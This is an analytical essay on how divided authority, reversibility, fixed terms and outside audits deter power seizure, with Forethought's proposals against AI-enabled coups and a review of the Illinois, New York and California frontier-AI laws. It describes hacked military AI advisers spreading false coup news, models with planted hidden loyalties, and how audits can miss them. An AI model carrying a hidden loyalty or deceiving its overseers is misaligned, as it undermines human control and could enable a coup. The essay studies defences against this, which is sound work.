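Control of a second steel mill comes all at once, so a limit on the size of each move can't keep the gain small. But a structural cap can lower the chance that the breach succeeds or shorten the time the result lasts. Suppose the supplier can buy the mill only if the mill's shareholders, the regional government and a competition authority all approve. If it has a 50 percent chance of winning over each of them, and they decide independently, its chance of getting all three approvals is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. Permanent entrenchment was worth attempting only if the chance of success was above 23 percent, so the supplier does better to leave the mill alone. Requiring only two approvals wouldn't deter it, because its chance would be 25 percent.

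### Bodies that fail together

This arithmetic works only if the approvers are independent. If all three rely on the same AI system to judge the purchase, and the supplier has an even chance of misleading that system, the supplier's chance of success goes back to 50 percent.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. Let u be the chance that a common cause decides all three approvals at once, with even odds, and suppose that the approvers otherwise decide separately. The supplier then succeeds with probability

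0.5u + 0.125(1 − u),

which exceeds 23 percent once u is above about 0.28. Adding approvers reduces only the second term. If u is 0.5, the supplier has at least a 25 percent chance of success even against a hundred approvers.

Forethought describes how an army could acquire such a weakness without anyone choosing it. In its scenario, several companies sell AI advisers to the armed forces, but most officers use the same one because it is better than the rest. A few plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. Buying from several companies may not help if they all build their products on one developer's AI.

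### Making the result easy to undo

Reversibility can partly substitute for an extra approver. If entrenchment has a 98 percent chance of surviving each period, the threshold at δ = 0.95 rises from 23 to 32 percent, and two independent approvals become enough.

Competition law uses both methods. In the United States and the European Union, companies must notify the authorities of large mergers and wait for a review, and a court can later order a company to sell what it bought. Suppose the supplier has a 50 percent chance of getting through the review. If it does, there is a 10 percent chance each year that a court makes it sell the mill, after which it earns the punishment payoff of 4. The review alone wouldn't deter the supplier, because a breach is worthwhile if the chance of getting through is above 23 percent. The court alone wouldn't either, because owning both mills would be worth about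 259, compared with 200 from keeping faith. Together they deter it, because they raise the chance it would need of getting through the review to 67 percent.

However, a court order to sell the second mill does not give the customer another place to buy steel if the supplier has already scrapped the mill's furnaces and dismissed its engineers. The authority could prevent this by making the supplier run the mills as separate businesses for some years. Similarly, a ministry that hands its work to AI systems could keep enough trained staff to take the work back.

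A fixed term of office sets the date on which power ends. If a seized position yielding 30 per period ended after exactly five periods, it would be worth about 198, so nobody would gain by seizing it even if success were certain. If it lasted six periods, it would be worth about 218. But a government that can postpone the election can stay in power for as long as it likes. A publicly known date makes postponement harder because, as in Fearon's account of elections, everyone can see when a ruler breaks the rule.

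Staggered terms slow the capture of a whole body. About a third of US Senate seats come up every two years, so a party that started with none and won every contest would need two elections to gain a majority. Its opponents would have two years after the first election to respond.

Fixed terms also make influence over officials less valuable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress, and that incoming committee chairs are promising to investigate technology companies. A company that spent years winning over the outgoing chairs will have to start again with their successors in January.

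### Motives for defending a division

In *Federalist 51*, written in 1788 to win support for the US Constitution, James Madison argued that to keep the branches of government separate, each should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others or setting their pay. Each also needed legal means and personal motives to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. The states and the federal government would also check each other.

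Madison's rules on appointments and pay are meant to make the branches independent, but a political party can undo that independence. When the president's party also controls both chambers, all its members stand to lose if the president looks weak. Party loyalty then gives both chambers the same reason not to restrain the president, so two chambers may offer little more protection than one.

Guimaraes and Sheedy (2015), in *Guarding the Guardians*, ask how a law can bind rulers when nobody stands above them. In their model, the rulers encourage people to invest by promising to leave them most of the proceeds. Once people have invested, the rulers would rather take everything, and they can do so by overthrowing their own arrangement and setting up a new one. Sharing power more widely solves this problem, because more people would lose their positions in an overthrow. Bribing potential rebels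 doesn't, because the money has to come from other people, who then have more reason to rebel.

For example, suppose ten people are enough to rule a country but twenty share power. A new regime would keep only ten positions, so at least ten of the present rulers would lose theirs. They would defend the arrangement to protect their incomes, even if they don't care about the investors. In the model, rulers can make a credible promise only by sharing power this way. They still share less than would be best for the country, because a partner with equal power must receive an equal income.

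The model assumes that a regime needs people to defend it. If one ruler's AI systems could defeat the other nineteen rulers, those rulers' willingness to fight would no longer protect anyone. The result also suggests that the heads of an AI company, if the decision were theirs alone, would share control with fewer people than the public would want.

### A veto with nothing behind it

People with a motive to resist also need the means to do it. Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, study dictators who would like to give up power without losing everything. By a count they cite, 39 of 80 transitions to democracy since 1945 took place under a constitution that the old regime had written, often with vetoes to protect itself. They argue that a veto on paper isn't enough, because the new government can declare the constitution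 invalid or find a way around it, while taking care to leave the old rulers just enough that a coup isn't worth the risk.

Suppose a military regime has a 10 percent chance each year of falling to a revolution, which would permanently shrink the economy by a fifth. With δ = 0.95, staying in power is worth 6.2 years of the state's total revenue to the regime. If it hands over the whole government, a later coup will be worth only 80 percent as much to it, so the new government doesn't have to leave it more than 5.0 years of revenue. The regime therefore stays in power, although both sides could gain by avoiding a revolution.

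Now suppose the regime can hand over the government but keep direct control of part of the revenue. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that democracy becomes secure and the regime loses its share for good. In Fearon and Francois's model, the regime keeps about two-thirds of the revenue until then, which is worth 6.9, so the handover is now worthwhile. The elected government can't take the regime's share just by passing a law and would have to risk a fight.

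In the 2008 constitution, Myanmar's army reserved for itself a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any amendment. The constitution also barred the opposition leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, from becoming president. When her party won the 2015 election, it created the post of State Counsellor, above the president, and gave it to her. The generals hinted at a coup and then gave way. Yet in 2020 the army's bloc defeated all 114 amendments that her party proposed to reduce the army's role.

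Fearon and Francois think the army's real protection was the direct control it and its allies had over much of the country's administration, the jade trade and two huge business groups. This is plausible, but we can't tell from one country how much the written veto added, because an armed force backed it throughout.

The same distinction applies to oversight of AI. An overseer with a legal right to stop a system cannot directly enforce that right without access to the computers that run it. But if changing the system requires two keys and the overseer holds one, a company cannot get past the overseer just by reinterpreting a rule.

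### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Forethought proposes rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and access shared among several parties. Under the rules, developers would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or plant hidden loyalties. No single official would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought admits that these rules are hard to write because the law is sometimes unclear and some dangerous acts may be legal.

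Audits need deep access to find a hidden loyalty. Forethought cites an experiment in which Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team that could only query the model failed, while those with access to its training data succeeded. This was a small test of one planted objective, and a company head with a loyal AI workforce might hide a loyalty far better. Forethought also proposes splitting development among separate teams, having several people review the code, and having several parties keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the model since it was finished, but it can't reveal a loyalty planted during training.

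Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10 percent chance of selling systems with a hidden loyalty. If a coup needs all three suppliers' systems, the chance that all are compromised is 0.1 percent. But if one supplier's systems are enough, the chance that at least one is compromised is 27 percent, compared with 10 percent if the army had only one supplier. More suppliers therefore make an army safer only if the uncompromised systems can stop the compromised ones.

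Sharing access to advanced AI involves a similar trade-off. In the earlier contest, the actor's chance of success fell from 53 to 10 percent once its opponents had caught up. But each additional user might misuse the system. Forethought would therefore share strategic planning tools widely, give hacking tools first to people who defend critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee weapons research.

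Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It replies that a government can't by itself rewrite its contract with an AI company, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Many leaders might also never plan a coup unless they had an easy opportunity. The last point is the most persuasive, because a safeguard then only has to prevent temptation, which is easier than withstanding a determined attack.

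Forethought also recommends strong, independent company boards, but outsiders with enough influence can evidently put pressure on a board. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 as the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. He returned 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied the board directly. The directors may have had good business reasons for taking him back.

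### State laws and outside audits

Illinois has gone further than other US states in requiring outside audits. SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each company must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the act. TechNet, an industry group, objected that this makes private firms reach highly subjective judgments (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

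The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the auditor's pay from depending on the result. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The company must let the auditor see all the material it reasonably needs, but may redact the published report to protect trade secrets or security. Redactions can matter a lot, as METR found when Anthropic removed most of its best evidence from a public report.

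The act would expose a coup plot only by accident. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by helping to make certain weapons, committing serious crimes without supervision or evading control. It doesn't mention seizing power, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Companies must describe how they protect unreleased models from unauthorized changes, including changes by insiders, so an auditor might notice an engineer planting a hidden loyalty in a model. But if the chief executive had authorized the change, the auditor might find nothing wrong.

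As of December 2026, no company has to undergo this audit yet. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. New York's law takes effect on the same day, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). California's AI transparency law is already in force, but audits are voluntary under both the state's separate scheme for registering auditors and the White House accord.

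According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws together cover any developer with users in those states. A company that won over one legislature would therefore still face the other two. But the laws share the same computing threshold and much the same list of dangers, so none of them covers a model just below the threshold or a danger that all three lists omit.

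Congress could also override all three at once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced a year later, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits. One of the Act's sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

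Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2. At the debate she describes, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, said that differing state rules are especially costly for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, replied that even a three-year ban on state rules would be too long in a field that changes this fast. A federal minimum that states could exceed would keep authority divided, but companies would still have to follow several sets of rules.

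### How a division can break down

Bodies that are supposed to check one another can collude. They deal with one another for years, so the concern for future dealings that keeps a supplier honest can also hold a conspiracy together. Dividing authority still helps, because a supplier that needs accomplices has to share the gains. If it splits 30 per period equally with three accomplices, it gets 7.5, which is less than the 10 it earns honestly. If the total is 60, its share is 15, and the plot is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds about 55 percent. This protection disappears if the supplier can cheat its accomplices afterwards and they don't foresee it. Competition authorities also counter collusion by sparing the first cartel member that confesses.

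An emergency can concentrate authority that a constitution has divided. Myanmar's generals used a constitutional state of emergency to take power in February 2021, on the day the newly elected parliament was due to meet. They alleged election fraud but never produced evidence. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, legislators got past soldiers and police to enter parliament and voted within hours to end it.

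Making emergency powers expire is a better remedy than banning them, which would be reckless because delay in an emergency may lead to deaths. In South Africa, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60 percent of its members. This safeguard works only if the legislature can still meet.

Vetoes can also protect someone who has already seized power. Suppose three bodies must all agree to remove an entrenched actor, and each has a 50 percent chance of being willing in any year. The actor then has a 12.5 percent chance of being removed each year, and at δ = 0.95 its position is worth about 234, more than the 200 from keeping faith. If any one of the bodies can remove the actor, the chance rises to 87.5 percent and the value falls to about 110. So it should take all three bodies to grant a dangerous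 power, but only one to end it. For example, an AI system might need three approvals before it could run a power grid, and any of the three approvers could return control to human operators. But one timid or corrupt approver could also end a useful arrangement.

Finally, someone has to enforce the division, and an actor may capture the enforcer. If capturing a court would let the supplier ignore all three approvers, a 20 percent chance of doing so raises its chance of success from 12.5 to 30 percent. Three independent enforcers, any of whom can act alone, lower it to about 13 percent. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, although the act protects employees who report violations. If that office did nothing, California and New York could still act under their own laws, unless Congress had overridden them.
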